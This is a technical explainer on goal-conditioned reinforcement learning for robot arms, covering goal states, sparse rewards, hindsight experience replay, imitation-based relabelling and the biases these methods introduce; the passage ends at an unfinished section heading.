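# Specifying desired robot behaviour with explicit goal states: goal-conditioned reinforcement learning and its limits

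## What does it mean to tell a robot what to do by giving it a goal state?

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a method for training robots, and other learning programs, in which a person specifies a task by describing its result. This description, called the goal state, might be the position where a block should lie. The robot has to find the movements that achieve it. Other methods require the person to provide more, such as a programmed sequence of motions or a formula that scores every moment of the robot's behaviour.

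In the field's standard task, a robot arm has to push a block to a marked spot on a table. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues published a simulation of this task in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using the Fetch, an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The Farama Foundation's *Push*, the manual page for the current version, lists every number in the simulation's inputs and outputs.

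### The block, the arm and the goal

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. In the pushing task, the program chooses an action for the arm 25 times a second. Before each choice it reads the state, a description of the robot and its surroundings at that moment that is complete enough to predict what each action will do. Here the state is a list of 25 numbers. The action is a list of four numbers. Three shift the gripper along the three dimensions of space, and the fourth would open and close the fingers, which stay locked shut in this task. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action.

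After every action the robot receives a reward, which is a single number, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over an attempt. Later rewards usually count for less because the designer multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. A value function estimates this discounted sum, either from a state or from a particular action in that state. With a good estimate, the learner can evaluate a push halfway through, before the block reaches its final position.

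All of this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and it ties a policy to one task. If the reward favours a block at one particular spot, the trained policy pushes blocks to that spot, and a new spot means a new reward and new training. The goal-conditioned version makes the spot an input. In their survey of the field, Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, write the change as three additions to the ordinary problem:

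- a goal space G, the set of all goals that anyone can give to the robot;
- a probability distribution over G, which supplies the goals for practice;
- an achieved-goal mapping φ, a function that reads off from any state which goal that state fulfils.

The policy becomes π(a | s, g), the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. The value function also takes g as an input. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, averaged over the distribution of goals.

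For the block, φ copies three of the 25 numbers, the block's position, and discards the rest. A state s counts as a success if

|φ(s) − g| ≤ ε

which means that the straight-line distance between where the block is and where it should be is no greater than the tolerance ε, 5 cm in this task. The reward follows directly from the test:

r(s, a, g) = 0 if |φ(s′) − g| ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise

where s′ is the state after action a. Researchers call such a reward sparse, because it registers only whether the robot has reached the goal and gives no credit for getting closer. An attempt lasts 50 steps, or two seconds. A policy that leaves the block away from the mark for 30 steps and on the mark for the other 20 collects −30; one that never gets it there collects −50. Leaving the discount and the time limit aside, the value of a state under a policy that reaches the goal and stays there is the number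 of steps still to go, with a minus sign in front.

The goal fixes only a small part of the state, the block's three coordinates, and the height is always the same because the block has to end up on the table. Of the other 22 numbers, three are redundant because they give the block's position relative to the gripper. The remaining 19, which describe where the gripper finishes, how the fingers are positioned, which way the block faces, and how fast everything is moving and turning, are free. The reward is 0 whether the block has turned 90 degrees with the gripper leaning on it or sits square with the arm well clear. The term "goal state" is therefore slightly misleading, because the goal is usually an enormous set of states, any of which counts as success.

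*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) pairs each goal g with a yes-or-no test on states, and the robot's task is to reach any state that passes. A designer can make the goal space identical to the state space and require an exact match, or test only one coordinate. For a point on a plane, the goal might be a particular value of x, with any value of y accepted.

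### The trouble with scoring behaviour by hand

The appeal of goals is easiest to see by comparison with a shaped reward, which has added terms meant to guide the learning. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When every attempt began with both bricks on the table, the arm learned nothing from a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for anything else, because random movement practically never stacks a brick. The researchers therefore wrote a shaped reward with five components. The arm received 0.125 for having its fingers at the first brick, 0.25 for holding that brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for the completed stack. The other two terms rose smoothly, one as the fingers approached the first brick and the other as the held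 brick approached the second.

When the arm was rewarded for grasping as well as stacking, it learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching helped it learn to grasp sooner, but it still did not learn to stack. It did so only after the smooth reward terms were added.

The arm found several ways of collecting reward that its designers had not intended. One version of the reward produced a grip that was useless for stacking. Under another, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In the case that became famous, the arm flipped the brick over. Popov and colleagues traced this to a grasping reward calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which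 is raised when the brick lies upside down. The paper uses the case to introduce specification gaming, which means meeting the stated objective in a way its author did not intend.

Andrychowicz and colleagues cite the five-term reward as a reason to look for something simpler. They argue that designing such a reward takes expertise in both reinforcement learning and the task, and is impossible when nobody knows beforehand what good behaviour looks like. A designer who specifies only the result has no weights to balance and gives the arm no rewards for partial progress to exploit. The simplest shaped reward, the negative of the distance to the goal, also needs no balancing, but Liu and colleagues point out that it can trap a learner when the robot must first move away from the goal to reach it.

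The only real problem with the plain success reward was that the arm never reached it. Popov and colleagues solved this by starting some attempts partway through a successful run, so that the arm was sometimes only a few moves from a finished stack. It then learned the whole task within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. Goal-conditioned learning has the same problem but a different remedy, hindsight relabelling, which stores an attempt in memory as if the state it reached had been its goal.

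A goal state does not by itself rule out the flipped brick either. Suppose the designer defines φ as the height of the brick's bottom face and sets the goal to the height of the other brick's top. If the two bricks are the same size, an upside-down brick on the table meets the goal exactly. Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller description of the result would need the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to be aligned with the top of the brick below. They add that it is easy to leave one of these out. A designer can therefore describe the result wrongly, even though describing a result is less work than scoring behaviour.

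### From logical formulas to neural networks

Goals of this kind are older than robot learning. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) describe a planning program for a robot that moves among boxes and doorways. The task "push a box to place b" becomes the logical formula (∃u)(BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), meaning that some box is at b. The planner searches for a sequence of operations leading from the present situation to one in which it can prove the formula. Any box will do, and the formula doesn't specify anything else about the room, much as the three coordinates don't for the block. But someone has to describe each operation to the planner in advance, including when the robot can perform it and which facts it makes true or false.

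Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, replaced the written account with trial and error. Her algorithm, DG learning, has no reward function at all, only a named goal, which may change from one moment to the next. As Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, defines it, DG(s, a, g) is the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the robot begins with action a and does as well as possible from then on. It is 0 when s is already the goal. Otherwise

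DG(s, a, g) = 1 + Σ T(s, a, s′) · min DG(s′, a′, g)

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the next action a′. In words: one step for the action just taken, plus the shortest expected route onward from wherever it leads. The program keeps a table of these numbers, starts from arbitrary guesses, and after each action moves the relevant entry some way towards 1 plus the smallest entry for the state it has arrived in. To act, it picks the action with the smallest entry. Apart from the sign, the result is the value function for a reward of −1 per step with no discount and an attempt that ends on arrival.

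Kaelbling also noticed that a step from s to s′ is evidence about the world whichever goal the robot was pursuing, so one step can update the table for every goal at once. With this addition, she reports, DG learning handled changing goals with an order of magnitude less data than Q-learning, then the usual method.

The drawback was that the table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. A grid of 100 squares with four moves needs 40,000 entries. Dividing each of the pushing task's 25 numbers into just ten bands would give 10²⁵ states, and the table would have to pair each one with every goal.

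In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a neural network, written V(s, g; θ), where θ is the network's adjustable weights. Earlier systems had learned a separate value function for each goal. Because neighbouring goals have similar values, a single network can estimate values for goals it wasn't trained on. In a small maze with deadly lava squares, they trained the network on half of all possible goals and got usable estimates for the other half. In a maze of four rooms, they trained it only on goals in three of them, and actions chosen by its estimates still led to goals in the fourth.

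In both tests they gave the network correct values to learn from, so the results are evidence that one network can generalise across goals. They studied the harder question of whether a robot can find those values by acting in separate experiments, including one on the video game Ms Pacman. Andrychowicz and colleagues built their robot policies on this network design.

### What the designer still has to choose

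For their maze tests, Schaul and colleagues said they would "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from" and used states as goals. Anyone who builds a working robot has to settle at least five things before training starts. Those choices differ between the pushing task and other tasks.

| Choice | Pushing the block | A different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal space | Spots on the table up to 15 cm from the gripper's starting point along each axis | Position and rotation of a block held in a robot hand, seven numbers in all (Plappert and colleagues) |
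| Mapping φ | Copies the block's position | Copies only the block's rotation (a variant of the same hand task) |
| Tolerance ε | 5 cm | 1 cm, and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of rotation (the hand task) |
| Time limit | 50 steps, 2 seconds | 150 steps, 7.5 seconds (the brick stacking of Popov and colleagues) |
| Arrive or stay | The block must stay at the spot | One arrival is enough (Kaelbling; Schaul and colleagues) |

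The first two choices limit what a user can ask for. For example, a user cannot tell the pushing robot to leave the block facing the wall, however skilled its policy, because φ discards the block's rotation.

The tolerance determines what counts as success. In the pushing task, the simulator places the block and the target at random in the same 30 cm square without keeping them apart, so some attempts begin with the block already within 5 cm of its target, and the arm succeeds by leaving it alone. The way a test combines several errors also affects what passes. In another task from Plappert and colleagues, a robot hand has to bring its five fingertips to given positions and succeeds when the mean error is under 1 cm, so a hand with four fingertips exactly in place and the fifth almost 5 cm off would pass.

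Any attempt that takes longer than the time limit counts as a failure. Even within the limit, a reward of −1 per step gives a quick shove a higher total reward than a gentle push that reaches the goal a little later.

Whether the robot must stay at the goal changes the behaviour it learns. In Kaelbling's experiments, a new goal replaced the old one as soon as it was reached. Under a rule like that, a hard shove that sends the block skidding across the mark would count as a full success. In the pushing task, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, an attempt doesn't end on success. It runs to the time limit, and the robot receives a reward of −1 for every step the block is more than 5 cm from the mark. A block that slides over the mark earns 0 for a few steps and then −1 per step again, so the best policy is to bring it to rest there. The goal doesn't specify the block's speed,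 and the robot learns to stop the block because the task's designers chose to let attempts continue after success.

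## How does a robot learn from attempts that miss the goal?

When a robot receives −1 for every step on which the goal is unmet, every action in an attempt that never reaches the goal earns the same reward, so the robot has no evidence that one action was better than another. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrated the problem with a task whose possibilities are easy to count. The state is a row of n bits, and each action flips one bit. The computer picks a starting row and a target row at random. The learner has n flips to reach the target, with a reward of −1 for every step spent anywhere else.

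The solution is to flip the bits that differ between the two rows, but the learner doesn't know the rules and has to discover this from rewards. It gets an informative reward only if it hits the target by chance. There are 2ⁿ possible rows, and n flips reach at most n of them, so the chance is at most n/2ⁿ. That is about 1 in 630 with 13 bits and about 1 in 22 trillion with 50.

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action for a given state and goal. On its own, it solved the task for up to 13 bits. They argue that encouraging it to seek out unfamiliar rows would not have helped, because it already visited many different rows and there were too many to explore. A shaped reward based on the number of wrong bits would work here, but a good shaped reward for a robot is much harder to find. With hindsight relabelling and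 the same reward of −1 or 0, the network easily solved the task for up to 50 bits.

### Storing each attempt more than once

The method, Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), changes what goes into the learner's memory. One round of training runs as follows:

1. Draw a goal g and a starting state, and run the current policy until time runs out, with some random actions mixed in.
2. Store each step of the attempt with its real goal: the state s, the action a, the reward r, the next state s′ and g.
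3. Pick one or more substitute goals that the attempt did reach. The simplest choice is φ(s_T), the goal that the final state fulfils.
4. Store each step again with a substitute goal g′ in place of g, and recompute the reward as if g′ had been the goal all along.
5. Draw a batch of stored steps at random, real and relabelled together, and use them to adjust the network.

In the last step, the network's estimate Q(s, a, g) moves towards

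r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. This is Kaelbling's rule for DG learning with rewards in place of step counts and a network in place of the table. A robot arm has a continuous range of actions, so it cannot compare them all to find the maximum. For the arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues used an algorithm called DDPG, which trains a second network, the policy, to output the action that the value network rates highest.

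Relabelling is valid because the goal influences the robot's actions but not the physics. If a push moves a block 4 cm to the left, the same push from the same state would have done so under any other goal. Only the reward depends on the goal, and the computer can calculate that afterwards. Kaelbling had used the same fact to update her table for every goal at once. Block positions are continuous, so HER can use only a few goals per step. It selects goals the robot reached, which guarantees some successes in the memory but biases the data when outcomes depend on chance.

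HER needs an off-policy learning algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen by some other policy. Q-learning qualifies because its update estimates the future reward if the robot takes action a and then acts as well as it can, regardless of why it took a. HER relies on this property more than usual. As Plappert and colleagues point out, ordinary off-policy data comes from a slightly older version of the same policy, whereas the actions in relabelled data were chosen to reach a different goal.

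The designer must also supply the mapping φ and a reward function that the computer can evaluate for any goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes HER as the most common form of goal relabelling and says it assumes a yes-or-no reward and a function that gives the one goal each state achieves. Both assumptions hold for a block on a table.

### One attempt worked by hand

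A learner starts with three bits set to 000 and must reach 111. If it flips the first bit, then the third, then the first again, it ends at 001 and misses the goal.

| Step | State | Action | Next state | Reward for goal 111 | Reward for goal 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | Flip first bit | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 100 | Flip third bit | 101 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 101 | Flip first bit | 001 | −1 | 0 |

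The memory now holds six steps, three with the real goal and three with the goal 001, and one of the six has a reward of 0. Suppose the attempt ends when the goal is reached, and the discount is 0.98, as in the original experiments. With the goal 001, the third flip is worth 0. The second flip leads to 101, from which one good flip finishes the task, so it is worth −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1. The first flip leads to 100, where the best available action is worth −1, so it is worth −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. The network's estimates approach these values over many updates, as the effect of the final 0 spreads backwards one step at a time.

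The attempt took three flips to make a change that needs only one. Flipping the third bit from 000 reaches 001 immediately and is worth 0, while the three-flip route is worth −1.98. Once some other attempt has tried the single flip, Q-learning chooses it over the longer route.

None of the relabelled steps has 111 as its goal, but they still help with 111 because one network handles all goals. It can learn that, for any goal, flipping a bit that differs from the goal raises the value. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible targets, too many to practise one by one, so the network must have learned a general pattern like this. The practice goals also get harder automatically. A random policy ends up in states that are easy to reach, and as the policy improves, it reaches states that a random one would not. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

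### Pushing, sliding and lifting

"Hindsight Experience Replay" also reports tests of its method, HER, on three tasks with a simulated Fetch arm. In pushing, the arm has to move a box across a table. In sliding, the target lies out of the arm's reach on a long slippery table, so the arm has to hit a puck just hard enough for friction to stop it at the target. In pick-and-place, the arm has to lift a box to a point in the air. An attempt counted as a success if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding.

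DDPG solved none of the three tasks without relabelling, but solved all three almost perfectly with it. Using a bonus for visiting rarely seen states instead of relabelling led to some progress on sliding but none on the other two tasks. Relabelling also helped when every attempt had the same goal, although the arm learned faster when the goals varied. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore advise training on many goals even when only one matters.

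"Hindsight Experience Replay" compared four ways of choosing the substitute goals. All except "final", which uses the state reached at the end of the attempt, store k copies of each step with substitute goals for every copy with the real goal.

| Strategy | Substitute goals for a given step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final | The one reached at the end of the attempt | Pushing and pick-and-place almost perfect |
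| Future | k goals reached later in the same attempt | Best overall, and the only one to solve sliding almost perfectly |
| Episode | k goals reached at any point in the same attempt | Pushing and pick-and-place almost perfect |
| Random | k goals reached at any point in training | Did not match the others |

The "future" strategy worked best with k at 4 or 8. At k = 4, four fifths of the stored steps have a substitute goal. Results got worse above 8 because too few steps with real goals remained. In the three-bit example, "future" could relabel the first flip with the goal 100, 101 or 001, and 100 would make that flip an immediate success. An action is most clearly connected to what happens soon after it, and Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded that the most valuable goals for replay are those the robot is about to achieve.

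The arm learned none of the tasks from shaped rewards, with or without relabelling. The researchers tried rewarding it for a small distance between object and target, and for reducing that distance at each step. They also tried rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object. They suggest that these rewards failed because distance is a poor measure of success, which depends on whether the object ends up within a given radius of the target, and because a distance score penalises clumsy early pushes. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

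A year later, however, Plappert and colleagues found that DDPG with HER could learn from distance-based rewards on a revised version of the tasks, though it did better with sparse ones. They think a sparse reward is easier for the value network, which only has to separate successes from failures. A distance reward also favours moving an object straight towards its target, when it may be better to get a proper grip first. Without HER, distance rewards were usually easier to learn from.

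Andrychowicz and colleagues also ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical Fetch robot without further training, and it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The policy had trained on exact box positions from the simulator, but on the real robot a separate network estimated the position from a camera image, with small errors. After retraining with random noise of about 1 cm added to the observations, the policy succeeded in 5 of 5 trials. Five trials are too few to measure the success rate precisely, since a policy that works 70% of the time would succeed in all five about one time in six.

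The physical test was also limited. The camera network located the box only once, at the start. The policy then ran in a simulation of the scene, and the real arm copied the simulated arm's joint angles. The real arm could carry out the planned movement, but the policy could not react if the box slipped.

### Help from the designer

With HER, the robot can learn only about changes that its attempts cause. If the arm never touches the box, the box stays where it began, and relabelling turns the attempt into a successful example of leaving it there. In *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, Zhang and Stadie (2022) tracked the share of attempts in which the achieved goal at the end differed from the one at the start. This share often rose before the success rate did.

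In pick-and-place, random movement hardly ever grips and lifts a box. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and started half of the training attempts from it. At first they could not train any policy for the task without this. They later found that the recorded state was unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air, and Plappert and colleagues dropped it. The table targets probably let the arm learn to move the box before it had to learn to lift it, although neither paper tests that explanation. The designer still helps the robot under this approach, by choosing the distribution of practice goals instead of the starting states.

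The researchers also simplified the problem by keeping the gripper at a fixed angle in every task. In the pushing task, the simulator allowed solid objects to overlap slightly, and the arm learned to press the box into the table so that the contact forces squeezed it out onto the target. This satisfied the goal, which specified only the box's position. The researchers stopped it by adding a penalty for the depth of the overlap, so even this demonstration of plain success-or-failure rewards needed a hand-written term in its reward.

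### Why −1 and 0 can work better than 0 and 1

A designer could instead give the robot a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. This adds 1 to every reward, and *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But when Zhang and Stadie trained the Fetch arm with both versions and kept all other settings the same, it performed far better with rewards of −1 and 0. They describe the choice as the difference between success and total failure.

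Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference to the size of the values. With rewards of −1 and 0, the values are roughly negative step counts. Adding 1 to every reward, which makes them 0 and 1, adds 1/(1 − γ) to every value, or 50 when γ is 0.98. Zhang and Stadie argue that an offset this large eventually makes learning diverge. They also tested a version that sets the value to 1 when the block reaches the target and ignores what happens afterwards. This keeps the values small but doesn't reward the arm for keeping the block there, and rewards of −1 and 0 still worked better.

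Work by Sun and colleagues suggests a different explanation, based on exploration. A new value network typically gives estimates near 0. When rewards are −1 and 0, 0 is the highest possible value, so the estimate for an action falls below those for untried actions when the robot tries it without success, and the robot turns to the untried ones. When rewards are 0 and 1, 0 is the lowest possible value, so untried actions have no such advantage. In a grid maze with its only reward in the far corner, subtracting a constant from all rewards helped Q-learning more than a bonus for rarely visited squares did.

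The advantage of −1 and 0 rewards is not general. On five other tasks, where the learner chose from a short list of actions, Zhang and Stadie found differences of about 3 points or less on four, and a lead of 11.5 points for −1 and 0 on the fifth. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) also uses HER but gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and its method consistently outperformed the competing methods in its tests. In *SUN*, an attempt ends as soon as the learner reaches its goal, so all values lie between 0 and 1 and the robot never has to learn to stay put. This avoids both of the problems that Zhang and Stadie identified.

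### Imitation in place of a value function

Value networks are hard to train because each estimate depends on other estimates. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduces goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which does not use a value network. GCSL treats every attempt as a successful demonstration of how to reach the states it passed through. For each pair of moments in an attempt, it records the earlier state, the action taken there, the later state as the goal, and the number of steps between them. It then trains the policy to predict the action from the other three. The robot makes more attempts with the updated policy, and the cycle repeats.

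The three-bit attempt passes through four states, which makes six such pairs. A 50-step attempt gives 1,275. In one of the six records, the state is 000, the goal is 001, three flips are left, and the action is to flip the first bit. Flipping the third bit would reach 001 at once, but the recorded action is sound under Ghosh and colleagues' definition of success, which is to be at the goal when time runs out. A robot that has to make exactly three flips must waste two of them. The definition gives the robot no reason to take the shortest route, and Ghosh and colleagues see a benefit in this because a slower route may be more reliable.

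They prove that imitation of this kind improves a lower bound on the chance of success:

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

Here J is the probability that the attempt ends at the goal, J_GCSL measures how well the policy π predicts the recorded actions, T is the number of steps, and C does not depend on π. The number α is the largest difference between π and the policy that collected the data. The bound is loose for long attempts. With T = 50 and α = 0.01, the middle term is 0.98, nearly the whole range of a probability. A second theorem covers tasks in which every action has a fixed result. If the data for such a task includes every action in every state, a policy that matches the data perfectly is also the best policy for reaching goals.

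Ghosh and colleagues reported that GCSL did better than value-based methods on several simulated robot tasks. Zhang and Stadie later compared the two approaches on five tasks from that work and found that value-based methods did better on most of them. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | GCSL | Q-learning with relabelling | Both together | Q-learning with selective imitation |
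|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a spot in a four-room maze | 78 | 86 | 83 | 96 |
| Land a spacecraft at a spot | 50 | 51 | 35 | 58 |
| Push a puck | 45 | 55 | 53 | 66 |
| Open a door to an angle | 19 | 84 | 76 | 89 |
| Turn a valve | 17 | 20 | 17 | 28 |

Several of these gaps are within the variation between runs, but the gap for the door is not. Q-learning did worse on all five tasks when it also imitated every recorded action, because many of those actions were detours like the one in the three-bit example. The last column shows the results when the learner imitated only the actions that, by its own value estimates, had brought it closer to the goal.

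### Relabelling as a guess about intentions

Hindsight relabelling asks which goal an attempt would have been right for. Inverse reinforcement learning asks nearly the same thing about any behaviour: given what someone did, which reward were they probably pursuing? Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, show that the two can be the same calculation. For an attempt τ and a set of possible tasks ψ, the best way to assign labels is

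q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) · exp(R(τ, ψ) − log Z(ψ))

where p(ψ) is how common the task is, R(τ, ψ) is the total reward that the attempt earns on it, and Z(ψ) measures how much reward the task offers in general. The last term stops easy tasks from claiming everything. Suppose an attempt earns 8 on an easy task with log Z = 9, and 5 on a hard one with log Z = 3. The easy task has the higher reward, but the scores are −1 and 2, so if the tasks are equally common the hard one is e³, or about 20, times more likely.

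HER's "final" strategy follows from this formula if the reward is 0 when the attempt ends at the goal and minus infinity otherwise. Every goal except the final state then has probability zero. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that this reward is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about". Zhang and Stadie object that it also differs from the reward Q-learning with HER uses in practice, which is −1 or 0 at every step. The derivation therefore explains why the final state is a sensible label, but it does not fully account for HER's success.

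The more general formula can label attempts for tasks other than reaching a state, such as walking with a certain mix of speed and posture, and can give an action more than one label. For example, if one recorded path runs from A to B and crosses another that runs from C to D, "final" labels the steps from A only with B, while the inverse method can also label them with D because they lead towards it too. On six goal-reaching tasks, the inverse method learned at least as fast as the older strategies. On some of these tasks, "final" did worse than relabelling with goals picked at random.

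When the goal is a sentence, there is no function φ that computes which instruction an attempt fulfilled. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model, a network that can describe images in words. Given a video of a failed attempt, the model outputs either an instruction that fits the video or a statement that nothing meaningful happened. If a robot was told to put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there instead, the attempt becomes an example of putting tape in a bowl. The model then scores other attempts at the original instruction against the new instruction, and can mark a doubtful case as half a success.

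Xu and colleagues use an on-policy algorithm, which is designed to learn from data collected by the policy it is currently improving. When OpenAI released the Fetch tasks, it listed combining hindsight experience replay (HER) with such algorithms as an open problem. The exact correction for relabelling divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all steps so far. In long attempts the product is close to zero, with a median of about 2 × 10⁻¹². Xu and colleagues instead correct each step separately and accept a small error. On a physical Franka arm, 160 training attempts raised the success rate from 0 to 56%, compared with 22% for the same algorithm without relabelling.

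## When does hindsight relabelling teach the wrong lesson?

Hindsight relabelling treats the actions in an attempt as a good way of reaching whatever outcome followed, which is wrong when the outcome was luck. If a robot tosses a block without aiming and it lands in a box, the relabelled record shows a successful toss with the box as its goal. Nothing in the record indicates that the next toss will land somewhere else. Researchers call this error hindsight bias. Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, compare it to the psychologist Fischhoff's finding that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely that outcome had been.

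### A throw and a push

An invented example shows how large the error can be. A robot has to move a block to one of ten spots, picked at random, with a single action. If it throws the block, the block lands on a random one of the ten spots wherever the robot aims, so a throw succeeds 10% of the time. A careful push, which the robot only ever tries towards its own target, succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise leaves the block on none of the ten spots. The robot stores each attempt once with its real goal and four times with the place the block reached as the goal.

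One throw in ten aims at spot 7, so the average throw adds 0.1 records with spot 7 as the real goal, and 0.01 successes. One throw in ten also lands there and adds four relabelled records, all successes, for an average of 0.4. Among records with spot 7 as their goal, throws therefore have 0.41 successes in 0.50 records and appear to work 82% of the time. A push towards spot 7 adds one real record, with 0.4 successes on average, and 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 relabelled successes. That is 2.0 successes in 2.6 records, or 77%. The robot learns to throw and succeeds 10% of the time, when pushing would have succeeded 40% of the time.

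The outcome depends on k, the number of relabelled copies. The throw's apparent success rate is (0.1 + k)/(1 + k), and the push's is 0.4(1 + k)/(1 + 0.4k).

| Relabelled copies (k) | Throw appears to succeed | Push appears to succeed | The robot learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | Push |
| 1 | 55% | 57% | Push |
| 2 | 70% | 67% | Throw |
| 4 | 82% | 77% | Throw |
| 8 | 90% | 86% | Throw |

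More practice doesn't help, because it leaves these proportions unchanged. Most of the throw's failures are missing from the memory. When a throw aimed at spot 3 lands on spot 5, it has also failed to reach spot 7, but no record with spot 7 as its goal includes that failure. The robot pushes towards spot 7 only when spot 7 is the target, so the memory contains every failed push towards it.

### When relabelling is safe

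Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that a similar error occurs in a whole family of tasks. They take any task with a finite number of states and add one action, a*, which moves the robot to a random state and freezes it there permanently. By their Theorem 1, if training with HER settles on a value function Q∞, then for every goal g and every state s in which the robot is not yet frozen,

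Q∞(s, a*, g) > Q*(s, a*, g)

where Q* is the true value. Freezing makes the example simple. A frozen robot never reaches another state, so the only substitute goal available after a* is the state where it happened to land.

An overestimate causes harm only if it makes a worse action look best. With one relabelled copy in the example above, both estimates are far too high, but the robot still pushes. Blier and Ollivier nevertheless say that HER will learn to choose a* every time. They tested this on a point that moves through a four-dimensional space, with random noise in every move. Once they added the freezing action, HER could not learn the task, while the same kind of Q-learning without relabelling could. With only the noise, HER learned faster than the alternatives, so a little randomness need not do much harm.

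Theorem 2 shows that the bias disappears if the task is deterministic (the current state and action completely determine the next state), every state can be reached from every other, and the robot has some chance of trying every action. HER's updates are then correct on average, and if the number of states is finite, training can settle only on the true value function.

The proof depends on HER picking its substitute goals after seeing where the robot went. If the same action could have led elsewhere, this selects the occasions when it happened to lead to that goal. In a deterministic task, an action has only one possible outcome in each state, so the selection can't favour lucky outcomes. The reachability condition ensures that every combination of state, action and goal can appear in the data.

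Blier and Ollivier consider the theorem a vindication of HER, because many simulated robot tasks are deterministic. Physical robots are a harder case, because the state that the policy reads, together with its action, has to determine the outcome. If that state leaves out the friction under a puck, the same shove from the same recorded state can stop the puck in different places, so the task is partly random for the robot even if the physics is deterministic.

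### Imitation can make a policy worse

GCSL, which imitates relabelled attempts, can go wrong in another way. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that one round of this imitation produces the policy

π(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) · Q(s, a, g)

Here β(a | s) is how often the robot took action a in state s, averaged over all the goals it was pursuing, and Q(s, a, g) measures how likely it was to reach g afterwards. Multiplying β by Q improves the policy, because it favours actions that lead to the goal. Averaging over goals can make the policy worse, because it mixes what the robot did for this goal with what it did for the others.

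The throw and the push also illustrate this. Suppose the robot starts by throwing and pushing equally often, and imitates only relabelled records. Throws make up 50% of its average behaviour. Pushes towards spot 7 make up just 5%, because the robot tries them only when spot 7 is the target. Multiplying by the true success rates gives 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the throw and 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 for the push, so the new policy throws 71% of the time. Each further round makes the policy worse. The last two columns show the effect of a correction that Eysenbach and colleagues propose.

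| Rounds of imitation | Share of throws | Success rate | Share of throws, corrected | Success rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 71% | 19% | 20% | 34% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| 3 | 94% | 12% | 2% | 40% |

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, on some tasks, imitation lowers the success rate in every round. In their example, which has two tasks and a single state, one round makes the policies about 13% worse. Larger networks and more data would not prevent this, because the calculation already assumes perfect learning from unlimited data. The averaging does no harm when different goals lead the robot through different states or call for similar actions. It is most harmful when goals share states but need different actions, which is more likely when the range of goals is wide and outcomes depend partly on chance.

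The correction trains a second network to predict the robot's average behaviour, divides the imitated policy by this average, and multiplies the result by the policy the robot was already using for that goal. In a small navigation task where one goal came up nine times as often as the other, plain imitation learned a good route only to the common goal, while the corrected version learned good routes to both. On the five tasks that Ghosh and colleagues had used for GCSL, the median improvement was only 3%, but it rose to 149% when the researchers skewed the actions in the data and to 62% when they skewed the goals. They suggest that the original tasks may be easy by accident, because their data are spread almost evenly.

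The full version of the correction provably converges to a nearly optimal policy, but it has to discard any relabelled attempt that the robot would have been much more or much less likely to make for the new goal. Eysenbach and colleagues left this step out of their main experiments because they found it unnecessary in practice, so the proof does not cover the version they tested. When only one goal matters, a simpler solution is to have the robot always practise for that goal. There is then nothing to average, and imitation with exact updates reaches the best policy. With HER, however, practising many goals helped even when only one mattered.

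### Larger rewards for relabelled steps

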